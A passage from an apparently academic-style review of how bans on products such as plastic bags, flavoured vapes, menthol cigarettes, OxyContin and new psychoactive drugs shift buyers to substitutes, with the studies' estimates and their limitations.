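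The experiment used 36 menus of cigarettes and e-cigarettes that differed in flavour, price, nicotine level and effect on health, and respondents could also choose neither. In this "best–best" design, respondents picked their favourite option and then the best of those that remained. The second choice is useful for studying bans because it shows what a person would choose if the first were unavailable. To simulate a ban, Buckell and colleagues restricted the flavour terms in the fitted model so that a banned flavour no longer made a product more attractive.

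The predicted effects depend on which product loses its flavours. Banning only flavoured e-cigarettes would lead more people to choose cigarettes, while banning only menthol cigarettes would lead fewer to do so. If both were banned, Buckell and colleagues predict that fewer people would smoke or vape overall, but more would choose cigarettes than before.

The last result can happen if many vapers quit nicotine and some others take up smoking. Suppose that 45 people in 100 choose cigarettes, 35 choose e-cigarettes and 20 choose neither. After the ban, the numbers are 48, 22 and 30. Ten people have given up nicotine, but three more smoke. If vaping does 5 per cent of the harm of smoking, total harm rises by about 5 per cent.

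Under the same assumption, even a small shift to cigarettes matters. Suppose smoking is 20 times as harmful as vaping, and 40 per cent of those who lose their flavoured e-cigarette switch to a tobacco-flavoured one that is equally harmful. The ban then increases harm among existing users once more than 3 per cent switch to cigarettes, since 0.4 + 0.03 × 20 = 1. If smoking is only twice as harmful, the threshold is 30 per cent. A menthol cigarette ban carries less of this risk, because smokers who switch to e-cigarettes face less harm and those who switch to plain cigarettes face about the same.

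These calculations use a sample of adult smokers and recent quitters, so they leave out people who have never smoked. A flavour ban may stop some teenagers from starting to vape, and the calculations can't include that benefit. The predicted rise in smoking could be right for the adults sampled even if the ban did more good than harm overall.

The size of the predicted shift is also uncertain. The forecast comes from an exploded logit model, which treats a ranking as a series of separate choices. In its basic form, the model assumes the same proportional switching that did not hold for the vending machines. If vapers are more attached to vaping than the model allows, more will switch to tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, and fewer to cigarettes, than it predicts.

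Unlike the vending trial, a choice experiment can vary prices and include products that don't exist yet. But choosing "neither" on a screen is easier than giving up nicotine, so the forecast may overstate how many people would quit. Respondents also read about each product's health effects on the menu, while in a shop they rely on their beliefs, which may be wrong. The forecast can be checked against shop records from places that have banned flavours, if those records cover both products and include neighbouring areas.

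### Asking buyers of wildlife products

For goods such as bear bile and rhino horn, a survey can offer a choice between the wild product, a farmed or synthetic version, and nothing. It can also help identify the substitutes. In *Banning Wildlife Trade Can Boost the Unregulated Trade of Threatened Species*, Kubo, Mieno and colleagues (2025) had to infer likely substitutes for three banned Japanese species from trade names, internet searches and biological relatedness, whereas a survey could have asked buyers directly.

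A survey about a wildlife ban needs to include an illegal option, because a ban rarely makes the wild product unobtainable. Suppose a survey offers 100 users of wild bear bile only a synthetic version or nothing, and 60 choose the synthetic and 40 choose nothing. If the survey also offered wild bile from an illegal seller, at a realistic price and risk, 35 might choose the synthetic, 45 the illegal product and 20 nothing. Without the illegal option, the survey would overestimate both the number who switch to the legal substitute and the number who stop.

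Whether someone would accept a substitute also depends on why they insist on the wild product. A patient who believes that wild bile is more potent might accept a synthetic version if a trusted doctor recommended it, and a buyer who fears fakes might accept one with a reliable seal. Neither the recommendation nor the seal would persuade the status buyers whom Midgette and Gore describe. Researchers can test these explanations by changing one detail at a time, such as by showing the same synthetic product with and without a doctor's recommendation. If the recommendation makes no difference, doubts about potency are probably not the main obstacle, or the respondents don't trust the doctor.

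Users may not admit to a crime, so the survey may miss the people whose choices matter most. One way round this is a list experiment, in which half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I bought wild bear bile last year". If the average count is 1.9 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, about 20 per cent bought it, although nobody has had to say so directly. This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 32 per cent. The method also measures only how common illegal buying is, so researchers still have to ask what those buyers would choose instead.

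## Shop sales before and after product bans

Till records show what people bought after a real ban, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say they would do. But the records leave out illegal sales and many small shops, and they don't show how people use products at home. Home use matters for plastic bags because many people were reusing their free shopping bags.

### Plastic bags in California

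Between 2007 and 2015, 139 Californian cities and counties banned shops from handing out thin plastic carryout bags. Shops could still sell paper bags for a small fee, and the bans didn't cover bin bags. Taylor (2019), in *Bag leakage*, estimates that the bans removed 40 million pounds of carryout bags a year, but that shoppers bought 12 million pounds more bin bags, offsetting 30 per cent of the reduction in plastic by weight.

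Because the towns adopted bans on different dates, Taylor could compare shops under a ban with shops in towns that didn't have one yet. The sales records came from 546 retailers, including supermarkets and pharmacies, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Banning Plastic Bags Doesn't Work as Intended*. *Bag "Leakage"* (Taylor, 2017), an early draft, compares each shop's sales with its own earlier sales and removes the seasonal changes that all shops share. In the draft's sample, sales of small bin bags showed no trend before the bans, jumped in the first month and stayed high. Their price didn't change at first and later rose by about 4 per cent, so discounts can't explain the jump.

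Tills don't record free bags, so Taylor also used observers' counts of bags at seven shops near San Francisco. Customers used an average of 3.73 plastic bags each where there was no ban. Where there was a ban, they averaged half a paper bag, one reusable bag and no thin plastic bags.

The University of Georgia's *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales* describes a 2022 study by the economists Yu-Kai Huang and Richard Woodward, who compared counties with bag bans or fees to counties with neither. They chose counties far enough apart that shoppers were unlikely to travel between them. Fees raised bin-bag sales about as much as bans did. Their percentages in the table below are for Californian communities.

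| Bin bag | Rise in sales, Taylor (%) | Rise in sales, Huang and Woodward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small (4 gallons) | 120 | 55 to 75 |
| Medium (8 gallons) | 64 | 87 to 110 |
| Tall (13 gallons) | 6 | little change |

The studies differ on whether sales of small or medium bags rose more, perhaps because they covered different shops and comparison areas. Sales of tall bags barely changed in either study.

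In Taylor's data, sales of small bin bags rose most because they are nearly the same as the banned thin carryout bags in size, material and weight. People had been lining small bins with carryout bags, which hold about four gallons, and after the ban they had to buy liners. Carryout bags are too small for a 13-gallon kitchen bin, so few people had a reason to buy more tall bags.

Small bags added less to the total than the percentages suggest, though, because shops sold few of them before the bans and a tall bag weighs about three and a half times as much. In the 2017 draft, which used data from fewer shops, tall bags added more plastic by weight than small bags did, even though tall bag sales rose by a much smaller percentage.

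Taylor infers from the extra bin bags sold that 12 to 22 per cent of carryout bags had previously served as bin liners. This share is the diversion ratio counted in bags, and the ratio by weight is higher because bin bags are heavier. Most of the plastic didn't come back because people who used to throw their shopping bags straight out had no reason to buy bin bags instead.

Taylor adds in *Plastic bag bans can backfire if consumers just use other plastics instead* (The Conversation) that reuse was more common among bargain hunters and people who bought pet or baby products, but had no clear link to income or politics. She also notes that the estimate has omissions, including thicker reusable bags and other second uses such as wrapping fragile items.

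Few shoppers avoided the bans by buying food elsewhere. AAEA's *It's in the bag?*, a summary of another paper by Taylor, reports that about 1.8 per cent of grocery sales moved to restaurants or to towns without a ban.

Huang and Woodward calculate that a bag policy reduces total plastic at any shop that used to hand out at least 326 carryout bags a day. This assumes about 127 pounds of extra bin bags a month and 0.013 pounds per carryout bag. If a carryout bag weighs 0.0077 pounds, as in Taylor's draft, the threshold rises to about 550 bags a day. At 3.73 bags per customer, that is roughly 150 customers a day, which a typical supermarket easily exceeds.

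### From weight to harm

Weight is a crude measure of harm. Thin bags blow into rivers and the sea, while bin bags usually go to landfill, so for litter the harm ratio of a bin bag is probably close to zero. Data from shoreline clean-ups support bans as a way to reduce litter. Plastic bags' share of the items collected fell by 25 to 47 per cent in areas with bag policies, relative to areas without them.

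The result for greenhouse gases is less favourable, mainly because shoppers used more paper bags. Taylor estimates the increase at 652 million bags a year, weighing over 80 million pounds, or twice as much as the plastic removed. *Skipping the Bag* (Homonoff, Kao and colleagues, 2021) cites a British life-cycle assessment which estimates that a paper bag has four times the warming effect of a thin plastic one.

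These figures allow a rough estimate of the bans' net effect on warming. At 0.0077 pounds per bag, the bans removed about 5.2 billion thin plastic bags, and shoppers used one extra paper bag for every eight removed. The extra paper bags cancel about 50% of the warming saved, and bin bags cancel another 30% if their effect is proportional to weight. That leaves about 20% of the saving. But the estimate omits thick plastic bags, which have five times the warming effect of thin ones, according to the assessment. One thick bag for every 25 thin bags removed would cancel the remaining saving.

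### When thicker bags stay legal

In August 2015, Chicago banned plastic bags thinner than 2.25 mils (thousandths of an inch) but did not restrict other bags. Several large retailers began handing out free plastic bags just thick enough to be legal, which contained about five times as much plastic as the old ones. The city repealed the ban on 1 January 2017 and a month later introduced a 7-cent tax on every disposable paper or plastic bag.

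Homonoff and colleagues placed observers at the exits of eight grocery shops in Chicago and four in suburbs without bag rules. The observers were encouraged to wear earphones or bring a book so they wouldn't look out of place. From November 2016 to March 2018, they recorded the bags of 24,002 customers.

During Chicago's ban on thin plastic bags, none of the customers observed in the city's shops used one. But 82 per cent still used a disposable bag, compared with 90 per cent in the suburbs. About half of these Chicago customers used thick plastic bags and half used paper. The share using disposable bags barely changed when the city lifted the ban. When the tax began, that share fell by 33 percentage points relative to the suburbs, because some customers brought reusable bags and about as many did without a bag. Compared with the ban, the tax reduced use per trip by almost four thin bags'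 worth of plastic and 0.7 of a paper bag.

The observers arrived more than a year after the ban began, so the study measures the effect of repealing it. If some customers had learned to do without bags during the ban, they might have kept the habit after the repeal, which would hide part of the ban's effect. But even if everyone had used disposable bags beforehand, the ban could have cut the share by only 18 points. The tax's effect also shrank, to 25 points by the end of the first year. Homonoff and colleagues had no data on bin-bag sales, so they couldn't count the leakage that Taylor found. They also had no data on reuse, but they estimate that customers would have to use thick bags roughly 20 times as often as thin ones before the switch could reduce environmental harm.

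Unlike the ban, Chicago's tax covered the substitutes. A ban can also work if it is combined with a charge on paper bags. In Richmond, California, this combination reduced the share of customers using disposable bags by 35 percentage points, about as much as Chicago's tax. *Bans vs. Fees*, Taylor and Villas-Boas's study of the Richmond policy, also found a significant increase in paper bag use.

California's statewide ban, which voters upheld in 2016, also left thick bags legal. Shops could sell plastic bags at least 2.25 mils thick for 10 cents or more if the bags were designed for at least 125 uses, according to CalRecycle's *Single-Use Carryout Bag Ban*. Very few customers brought them back, according to a consumer group's survey cited by Waste Dive. Californians threw away 157,385 tons of grocery and merchandise bags in 2014 and 231,072 tons in 2022, a rise of 47 per cent, according to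 state figures. The office of Sen. Catherine Blakespear cites this rise in *Ban on Plastic Bags being Provided at Grocery Store Checkouts Takes Effect* to support her law against thick checkout bags.

We can't estimate the first ban's effect from this rise without a comparison with another state. The pandemic also affected bag use, because shoppers couldn't bring reusable bags into grocery shops for a time, as OPB's *California's first plastic bag ban made things worse* (2024) points out. Tonnage is a poor measure of the number of bags. If every bag had been thin in 2014 and five times as heavy in 2022, a 47 per cent rise in weight would mean about 70 per cent fewer bags.

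Since 1 January 2026, Californian shops covered by the law have been allowed to offer only paper bags at the checkout. Based on the British ratios, a paper bag has four-fifths of the warming effect of a thick plastic one, so the climate benefit will depend mostly on how many customers bring their own bags.

### Flavoured vapes

With tobacco, the substitute can be more dangerous than the banned product. More than 385 American localities and seven states restrict the sale of flavoured e-cigarettes. *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2026) linked these rules to shop sales from January 2018 to March 2023 and found that vape sales fell substantially and cigarette sales rose, as the choice experiments had predicted. Shops sold 11 to 15 more cigarettes for every 0.7-millilitre vape pod they no longer sold. Most of the extra cigarettes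 were non-menthol, and they included brands especially popular with under-age smokers.

Whether that is a large shift depends on how many cigarettes a pod replaces. If a pod lasts a user as long as a pack of 20, the diversion ratio to cigarettes is 0.55 to 0.75, and the restrictions reduce harm only if vaping is more than 55 to 75 per cent as harmful as smoking. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026) cites a survey in which the average expert rated vaping 37 per cent as harmful as smoking. On that estimate, the extra cigarettes add back 1.5 to 2 units of harm for each unit removed. If a pod lasts as long as two packs, they add back 0.7 to 1 unit.

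Survey data on young adults show a similar ratio. The review *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* describes a study of almost 377,000 people aged 18 to 29. State restrictions reduced daily vaping by 3.6 percentage points and raised daily smoking by 2.2 points, or about 0.6 extra daily smokers for each daily vaper lost. The confidence intervals are wide, at 2.1 to 5.0 points for vaping and 1.0 to 3.4 for smoking. Studies of older adults have mostly found no significant change.

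The American sales data cover convenience stores, supermarkets, drug stores, discount stores and petrol stations, according to Reason's *Sales Data Indicate That Restrictions on Flavored Vaping Products Encourage Smoking*. They leave out specialist vape shops, where some of the laws still allowed flavours, so some of the apparent drop in pod sales may be purchases that moved to those shops. If so, vaping fell by less than the recorded sales did, and the number of extra cigarettes sold for each pod given up is higher than 11 to 15.

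Canada is a useful second test because it has stricter tobacco rules, including a ban on menthol cigarettes, mandatory plain packaging and a cap on the nicotine in vapes. Davis and colleagues estimate that provincial restrictions on flavoured vapes raised cigarette sales by 9.6 per cent. In petrol stations and convenience stores, the restrictions almost eliminated sales of flavoured and menthol vapes and raised sales of tobacco-flavoured and unflavoured ones by 123 per cent, from a small base. In the last year of the data, monthly vape sales were 0.025 units per person in provinces with restrictions and 0.047 in the others.

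The Canadian estimate is less reliable than the American one. The main cigarette comparison covers only five provinces with restrictions and four without. It relies on manufacturers' shipments, which can jump before a tax change or a new packaging rule. The first restrictions began in April 2020, when the pandemic was changing how people shopped. The vape figures come from a type of shop that accounts for only 31 per cent of national sales, and three provinces still allowed flavours in adult-only vape shops. Friedman and Pesko worked on both studies, so the two results are not fully independent.

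Results look different in San Francisco, which restricted all flavoured tobacco products, including menthol cigarettes. A review, *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery*, reports how average weekly sales changed there and in two other Californian cities.

| Change in sales (%) | San Francisco | San Jose | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tobacco products | −25 | −8 | −17 |
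| Cigarettes | −23 | −13 | −22 |
| E-cigarettes | +44 | +171 | +98 |

Cigarette sales fell by 10 percentage points more in San Francisco than in San Jose, but by only 1 point more than in San Diego. Neither comparison suggests that San Francisco's law increased smoking. But because the law covered both menthol cigarettes and vaping products, the drop in sales from menthol smokers quitting could hide a rise from vapers taking up cigarettes. Smokers could also have bought cigarettes outside the city.

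### Menthol cigarettes

Since plain cigarettes are about as harmful as menthols, the benefit of a menthol ban depends on how many smokers quit instead of switching.

Canada's provinces banned menthol cigarettes between 2015 and 2017. *Analysis of Wholesale Cigarette Sales in Canada After Menthol Cigarette Bans* (Chaiton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) compared each month's shipments with those of the same month a year earlier. Legal menthol sales fell to zero, and total cigarette sales fell by 4.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 8.2). The estimated fall in total sales ranged from 1 per cent in British Columbia to 14 per cent in Saskatchewan.

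These falls look too large. Menthols made up only about 5 per cent of Canadian cigarette sales before the bans, so a 4.6 per cent fall would mean that hardly any menthol smokers switched to non-menthol cigarettes. A 14 per cent fall is more than the ban could plausibly have caused. The study has no comparison group of provinces without a ban, so a tax rise or a campaign around the same time could account for part of the change. The sales figures also leave out some contraband.

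Massachusetts banned menthol cigarettes and other flavoured tobacco in June 2020. Ali, King and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Massachusetts law prohibiting flavored tobacco products sales*, report that cigarette sales in the state fell significantly, but note that shops in neighbouring states could still sell menthols. Asare, Majmundar and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Analysis of Changes in Cigarette Sales in Massachusetts and Bordering States*, say a major limitation of their earlier estimate was that it didn't account for purchases in the five bordering states.

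*A Longitudinal Study of Perceptions of the Massachusetts Menthol Ban* followed 27 menthol smokers at one hospital from a month before the ban to six months after it. After the ban, many still smoked menthols, which came from outside the state. The group is too small to show how common this was, but a fall in Massachusetts sales doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in smoking.

### Disposable vapes in the United Kingdom

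The United Kingdom banned the sale of disposable vapes on 1 June 2025 to reduce waste and discourage vaping among children. Rechargeable, refillable vapes stayed legal. Manufacturers already sold versions of well-known disposables with a charging port and a replaceable pod, often in the same flavours and at a similar price.

The ban gives vapers little reason to return to cigarettes or to stop vaping when shops sell such a close substitute. The ban's effect on waste depends on how long vapers keep each device. Someone who uses ten pods with one device throws away one battery instead of ten, but replacing the device after every pod doesn't reduce battery waste.

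Researchers can tell these two customers apart by the number of refill pods sold per device, but not by total vape sales. Comparing May and June 2025 would also miss part of the response, because the government announced its plan in January 2024, giving users well over a year to switch.

### When the producer makes the switch

In Chicago, the shops chose the thick bags and customers took what they were given. Producers can also choose the substitute when a product is restricted. Homonoff and colleagues mention that when Starbucks phased out plastic straws, its new strawless lid contained more plastic than the old lid and straw together. After Ontario banned menthol cigarettes, packs carried the word "smooth" instead of "menthol" or "fresh", according to *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban*.

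Buyers are even less likely to notice when the change is chemical. Bisphenol A (BPA), which is used in some hard plastics and food-can linings and in many till receipts, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. After regulators restricted it in baby bottles and shoppers began to avoid it, manufacturers introduced products labelled "BPA-free". Some of these contained bisphenol S or bisphenol F, which are chemically similar to BPA. Laboratory studies have found that both can also interfere with hormones, in some tests about as strongly as BPA. Replacing a harmful substance with one that turns out to be similarly harmful is called regrettable substitution.

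Manufacturers can easily end up replacing a banned chemical with one that has similar health effects. They want a replacement that works in the same process, and a molecule similar enough to do the same job may also have the same effect on the body. The switch doesn't show up in sales records because people buy the same cans and bottles as before, so researchers have to test the products or look for the replacement in people's urine. The European Union's 2024 ban on BPA in food packaging also covers other bisphenols classified as hazardous, so manufacturers can't comply by switching to one of those.

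## Deaths, prescriptions and drug markets after supply restrictions

The best evidence on whether restrictions shift buyers to illegal goods comes from drug policy, because death certificates, hospital admissions and drug surveys sometimes show illegal use that shop records can't. The most studied case is OxyContin, an American painkiller that its maker redesigned in 2010 to make it harder to misuse.

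### The OxyContin reformulation

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Each pill holds a large dose and releases it over 12 hours if swallowed whole. People who misused the drug crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one that was hard to crush or dissolve. The new pill relieved pain as before, and people could still misuse it by swallowing too many. In a national survey, reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014.

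The redesign took effect in every state at once, which left no unaffected state for comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how much misuse they had beforehand. The share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year, averaged over 2004–2009, ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. A state with little misuse had little to lose, so it can stand in for an unaffected one. Their basic model is

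Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + δₜMₛ + error

where Yₛₜ is deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, αₛ allows for lasting differences between states, γₜ allows for national changes and Mₛ is the state's earlier misuse rate. The number of interest is δₜ, the extra deaths in year t for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, compared with 2009.

For heroin deaths, δₜ stayed close to zero until 2010 and then climbed. By 2013, each extra point of earlier misuse predicted about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. States rarely differ by a whole point, so one standard deviation is a more realistic comparison. A state with misuse that far above the average had about 0.57 more heroin deaths per 100,000, on a baseline of 1.06.

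OxyContin misuse fell by 0.8 percentage points for each point of earlier misuse, so Alpert and colleagues estimate that each one-point fall in misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Since one percentage point is 1,000 people in 100,000, this implies one extra heroin death a year for roughly every 320 people who no longer misused OxyContin.

They also attribute up to 80 per cent of the national growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill. The death rate doubled over that period, and they calculate that it would have risen by 21 per cent without the new pill. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between states because it requires a prediction for a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

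Alpert and colleagues found no clear fall in deaths from other opioids to offset the rise in heroin deaths after the new pill was introduced, and no clear change in total overdose deaths, though the estimates are imprecise. Deaths from prescription opioids had already been rising faster in the high-misuse states, which makes it harder to estimate how many there would have been without the new pill.

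Death counts also can't isolate the diversion ratio, because they combine it with the harm ratio. If heroin kills its users at ten times the rate OxyContin does, the benefit disappears once one in ten former OxyContin users has switched to heroin. Treatment admissions suggest that heroin use grew substantially. In 2012, each extra point of earlier misuse predicted about 51 more heroin admissions per 100,000 people, but only 1.7 more heroin deaths per 100,000. Alpert and colleagues also cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users, in which 33 per cent had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those had moved to heroin. Only 3 per cent said they had stopped taking drugs. The survey was small and not a random sample, so it is weak evidence about the whole country.

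Leaving Florida out raises the estimate slightly, from 2.5 to 2.7 deaths, so the state's closure of many "pill mills" (clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone) in 2010 and 2011 doesn't seem to explain the result. Heroin prices didn't fall faster in the high-misuse states. Misuse of OxyContin predicted a rise in heroin deaths but misuse of painkillers in general didn't, which suggests that broader opioid policies weren't responsible.

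### The timing of the rise in heroin deaths

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used a statistical test on monthly records to find the month in which each trend most likely changed. Shipments of oxycodone stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tracks showed a downturn in that quarter, so a general crackdown on opioids is an unlikely cause.

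They then sorted states into four groups by earlier oxycodone consumption and heroin death rate, using the death rate as a sign of how easy heroin was to find. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, and rose most in states that were high on both measures. This suggests that a ban pushes more people towards a substitute when local dealers already sell it.

Evans and colleagues found no fall in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids after August 2010, because each prevented death from other opioids was replaced by a heroin death. This one-for-one replacement applies to deaths, and could hold even if most former OxyContin users never used heroin.

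Some researchers had pointed out that heroin use was rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths rose slowly from 2007, but that doesn't explain why the trend changed sharply in one particular month.

### What happened after 2013

Three years is a short time to judge a restriction that was also meant to prevent new addictions. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison to 2017 and found much worse results. Heroin deaths kept growing faster in the exposed states until 2016. Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, which is far more potent than heroin, also grew faster there from 2013. Cocaine deaths followed the same pattern, but almost only those that also involved a synthetic opioid.

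By 2017, a state one standard deviation more exposed to the reformulation had 4.7 more overdose deaths of all kinds per 100,000 people. Powell and Pacula think former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, and dealers met the extra demand with fentanyl and mixed it into other drugs. If so, some of those who died had never used OxyContin.

Powell and Pacula estimate that, nationally, the reformulation added 1.7 deaths per 100,000 in 2013, an increase of 14 per cent, and 11.6 in 2017, which more than doubled the overdose rate. They warn that the calculation extrapolates beyond the data, since it is again based on a hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse.

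The longer period also gives other causes more time to affect deaths. Fentanyl spread first in the eastern United States, where dealers mostly sold heroin as a white powder that was easy to mix with it. If eastern states also had more OxyContin misuse, the comparison would count deaths that depended on the local type of heroin as effects of the new pill. The 2011 turn in heroin deaths came before fentanyl was common, so fentanyl is less likely to explain it than to explain the 2017 total.

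First-time admissions to treatment rose faster in the exposed states, both for heroin and for opioids overall. Powell and Pacula therefore see no sign that fewer people were becoming dependent, a change that could eventually have offset the harm.

### Legal painkillers as substitutes

Heroin is illegal, so its role is only indirect evidence of displacement to legal goods. Other prescription opioids, which pharmacies still sold in crushable forms, were more relevant substitutes. Doctors prescribed them legally, although people who misused them often got them from friends or dealers.

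Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, argue that earlier researchers overlooked the largest substitute for OxyContin, generic oxycodone. DEA records released by a court, which cover every pain pill sold and its manufacturer, show that OxyContin made up only 3 per cent of oxycodone pills between 2006 and 2012. Its pills were stronger than most, and adjusted for strength its share was about 20 per cent. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Zhang and Guth estimate that 68 per cent of the lost OxyContin sales in metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse moved to generic oxycodone.

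They also dispute the link to heroin. Areas more exposed to generic oxycodone later had more heroin deaths, while areas more exposed to OxyContin did not. When they left generic oxycodone out of the model, the earlier result reappeared. They conclude that the new pill had no overall effect on heroin or opioid deaths.

Zhang and Guth found no statistically significant rise in heroin deaths until 2012, which seems to conflict with the turn in September 2010. Both results can be right, because a national trend can change before the gap between metropolitan areas is wide enough to detect. Their measure of exposure is also rough, because it combines local sales with state survey answers and uses questions about Percocet, one brand of oxycodone, to estimate misuse of the drug in other forms. Powell and Pacula's model accounts for painkiller misuse in general, and in that model only OxyContin misuse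 predicts the rise in overdoses. But that category is much broader than generic oxycodone, so their test doesn't settle the dispute.

A second legal substitute was Opana ER, a slow-release pill containing a related opioid, oxymorphone. Like the old OxyContin, it came in large doses and people could crush it. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that use of Opana ER roughly doubled in the 18 months after August 2010. Measured by strength, the increase equalled about 41 per cent of the fall in OxyContin. In Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan it nearly matched the fall, while in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii it came to about 3 per cent.

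Neither percentage is a precise diversion ratio. The 68 per cent applies to areas with high misuse and the 41 per cent to the whole country, so they can't be added together. The Opana figure comes from a simple comparison of two national trends, and some of the new users were patients taking it as prescribed. But Graham and colleagues also found that Opana use grew most in states that had used the most OxyContin, as would be expected if people were switching.

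In February 2012 the maker of Opana ER redesigned its pill too. Opana use fell back to its earlier level, and heroin deaths then rose fastest in the states where the drug had been popular. Some people seem to have switched from OxyContin to Opana and then to heroin, so a study that followed them for only a year would have recorded only a switch between two legal drugs. Graham and colleagues estimate that without the Opana stage, heroin deaths would have grown by up to 33 per cent less between 2009 and 2016. The redesigned pill was harder to crush, but more people injected it, and public health researchers link it to an outbreak of HIV in Indiana in 2015.

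### Hydrocodone moves to a stricter schedule

The closest test of whether restrictions shift demand to less controlled legal drugs is the DEA's rescheduling of painkillers that combine hydrocodone with another drug, such as Vicodin. On 6 October 2014 the DEA moved them from Schedule III to Schedule II, the strictest category for drugs with a medical use. Doctors could no longer authorise refills or, except in emergencies, phone in a prescription. Codeine combinations stayed in Schedule III and tramadol, a weaker opioid, was in Schedule IV, so doctors who wanted less paperwork could prescribe those instead.

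*Effect of US Drug Enforcement Administration's Rescheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Analgesic Products* (Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton, 2016) compared the year after the rescheduling with the year before.

| Change in a year (%) | Prescriptions | Tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocodone combinations | −22.0 | −16.0 |
| All other opioid painkillers | +4.9 | +1.2 |

If the other opioids together sold about as much as hydrocodone did, the diversion ratio is 0.22 in prescriptions and less than 0.1 in tablets. On these numbers, other legal opioids replaced less than a quarter of the lost hydrocodone. About three-quarters of the lost prescriptions were refills, and many patients probably didn't need the extra tablets.

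The ratio may be too low, however. American doctors were prescribing fewer opioids before October 2014, so sales of the alternatives might have fallen without the new rule. The total also combines weaker drugs with oxycodone, which was already in Schedule II. Studies of individual hospitals and clinics found that doctors turned to tramadol and codeine in particular. This switch could still reduce harm, since both drugs are weaker than hydrocodone at usual doses.

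Some doctors compensated by prescribing more hydrocodone per prescription. Among surgical patients in Michigan, the first prescription grew by the equivalent of about seven tablets, because patients who ran out could no longer get a refill by phone. This helps explain why the number of tablets fell by less than the number of prescriptions, and is a reason to count tablets when judging the rule.

A smaller group turned to illegal sellers online. Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids on buying through online illicit marketplaces*, used software to record sales on 31 "cryptomarkets", hidden websites where buyers pay in digital currency. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7 per cent of American sellers' drug sales, about twice the 6.7 per cent expected from the earlier trend. Sales of prescription sedatives, stimulants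 and steroids showed no such change, and neither did opioid sales outside the United States.

These comparisons make the new rule a plausible cause, although other opioid controls tightened over the same period. The doubling is weak evidence about the diversion ratio, because cryptomarkets sell a tiny amount of opioids compared with what pharmacies dispense. It matters more for harm, because fentanyl went from the least purchased prescription opioid on these sites in the summer of 2014 to the second most purchased two years later.

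### Banning new drugs one at a time

With new psychoactive drugs, the substitute is often a compound that hardly anyone had used before the ban. Mephedrone, a stimulant that became popular in Britain in 2009, began as a legal substitute for illegal drugs. Websites sold it openly as "plant food" while British ecstasy and cocaine were unusually weak.

Britain banned mephedrone and many related compounds, known as cathinones, in April 2010. Within weeks, websites were offering a product called NRG-1, supposedly a stimulant named naphyrone that fell just outside the ban. The government banned naphyrone in July. But when chemists bought and tested such products, most contained mephedrone or other cathinones that were already illegal. Sellers were passing off banned drugs as a legal substitute, so sales of NRG-1 would have greatly overstated how many people had switched to one.

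Users surveyed soon after the mephedrone ban reported paying about £20 a gram instead of £10, and many had begun buying from dealers. In the official crime survey for England and Wales, 4.4 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 had used mephedrone in the year to spring 2011, and 1.6 per cent two years later. The survey only began covering the drug after the ban, so it can't measure the initial effect. Ecstasy use in the same age group rose from 2.9 per cent in 2012–13 to 5.4 per cent in 2014–15. Some mephedrone users had probably gone back to ecstasy, which had become purer again by then.

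Synthetic cannabinoids, which sellers spray on plant material and market under names such as Spice, changed faster. The DEA banned five of them in March 2011, and manufacturers switched to compounds the ban did not cover, including XLR-11. In 2012, 16 people in six American states suffered acute kidney damage after smoking synthetic cannabinoids, and investigators linked several of the cases to XLR-11. By the time the DEA banned XLR-11 in May 2013, other replacements were on sale.

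Each ban in such a series can nearly eliminate its target and leave total use unchanged. The harm ratio is also unknown when the ban starts, because nobody has studied the next compound. Synthetic cannabinoids also attracted prisoners, soldiers and people on probation because standard drug tests didn't detect them. Natural cannabis was a poor substitute for these users even where it was easy to buy.

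### Laws that cover whole classes

A ban on every psychoactive substance, apart from exempt ones such as alcohol and nicotine, is meant to end this cycle. Ireland passed one in August 2010. The number of "head shops", which had sold the new drugs openly, fell from about 100 to about 10 within months. In the national drug survey, the share of adults who had used a new psychoactive drug in the past year dropped from 3.5 per cent in 2010–11 to 0.8 per cent in 2014–15. In a European survey, the share of young Irish people who had ever tried one rose from 16 per cent in 2011 to 22 per cent in 2014, but that figure includes people who tried the drugs before the ban and then stopped, so it is less suited to measuring the law's effect.

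Poland's experience was less encouraging. In October 2010, inspectors closed more than a thousand shops. Suspected poisonings from new drugs fell from 562 in 2010 to 176 in 2011, but rose to more than 7,000 in 2015. Better reporting by doctors explains some of the rise, but new compounds were also reaching users through websites and dealers.

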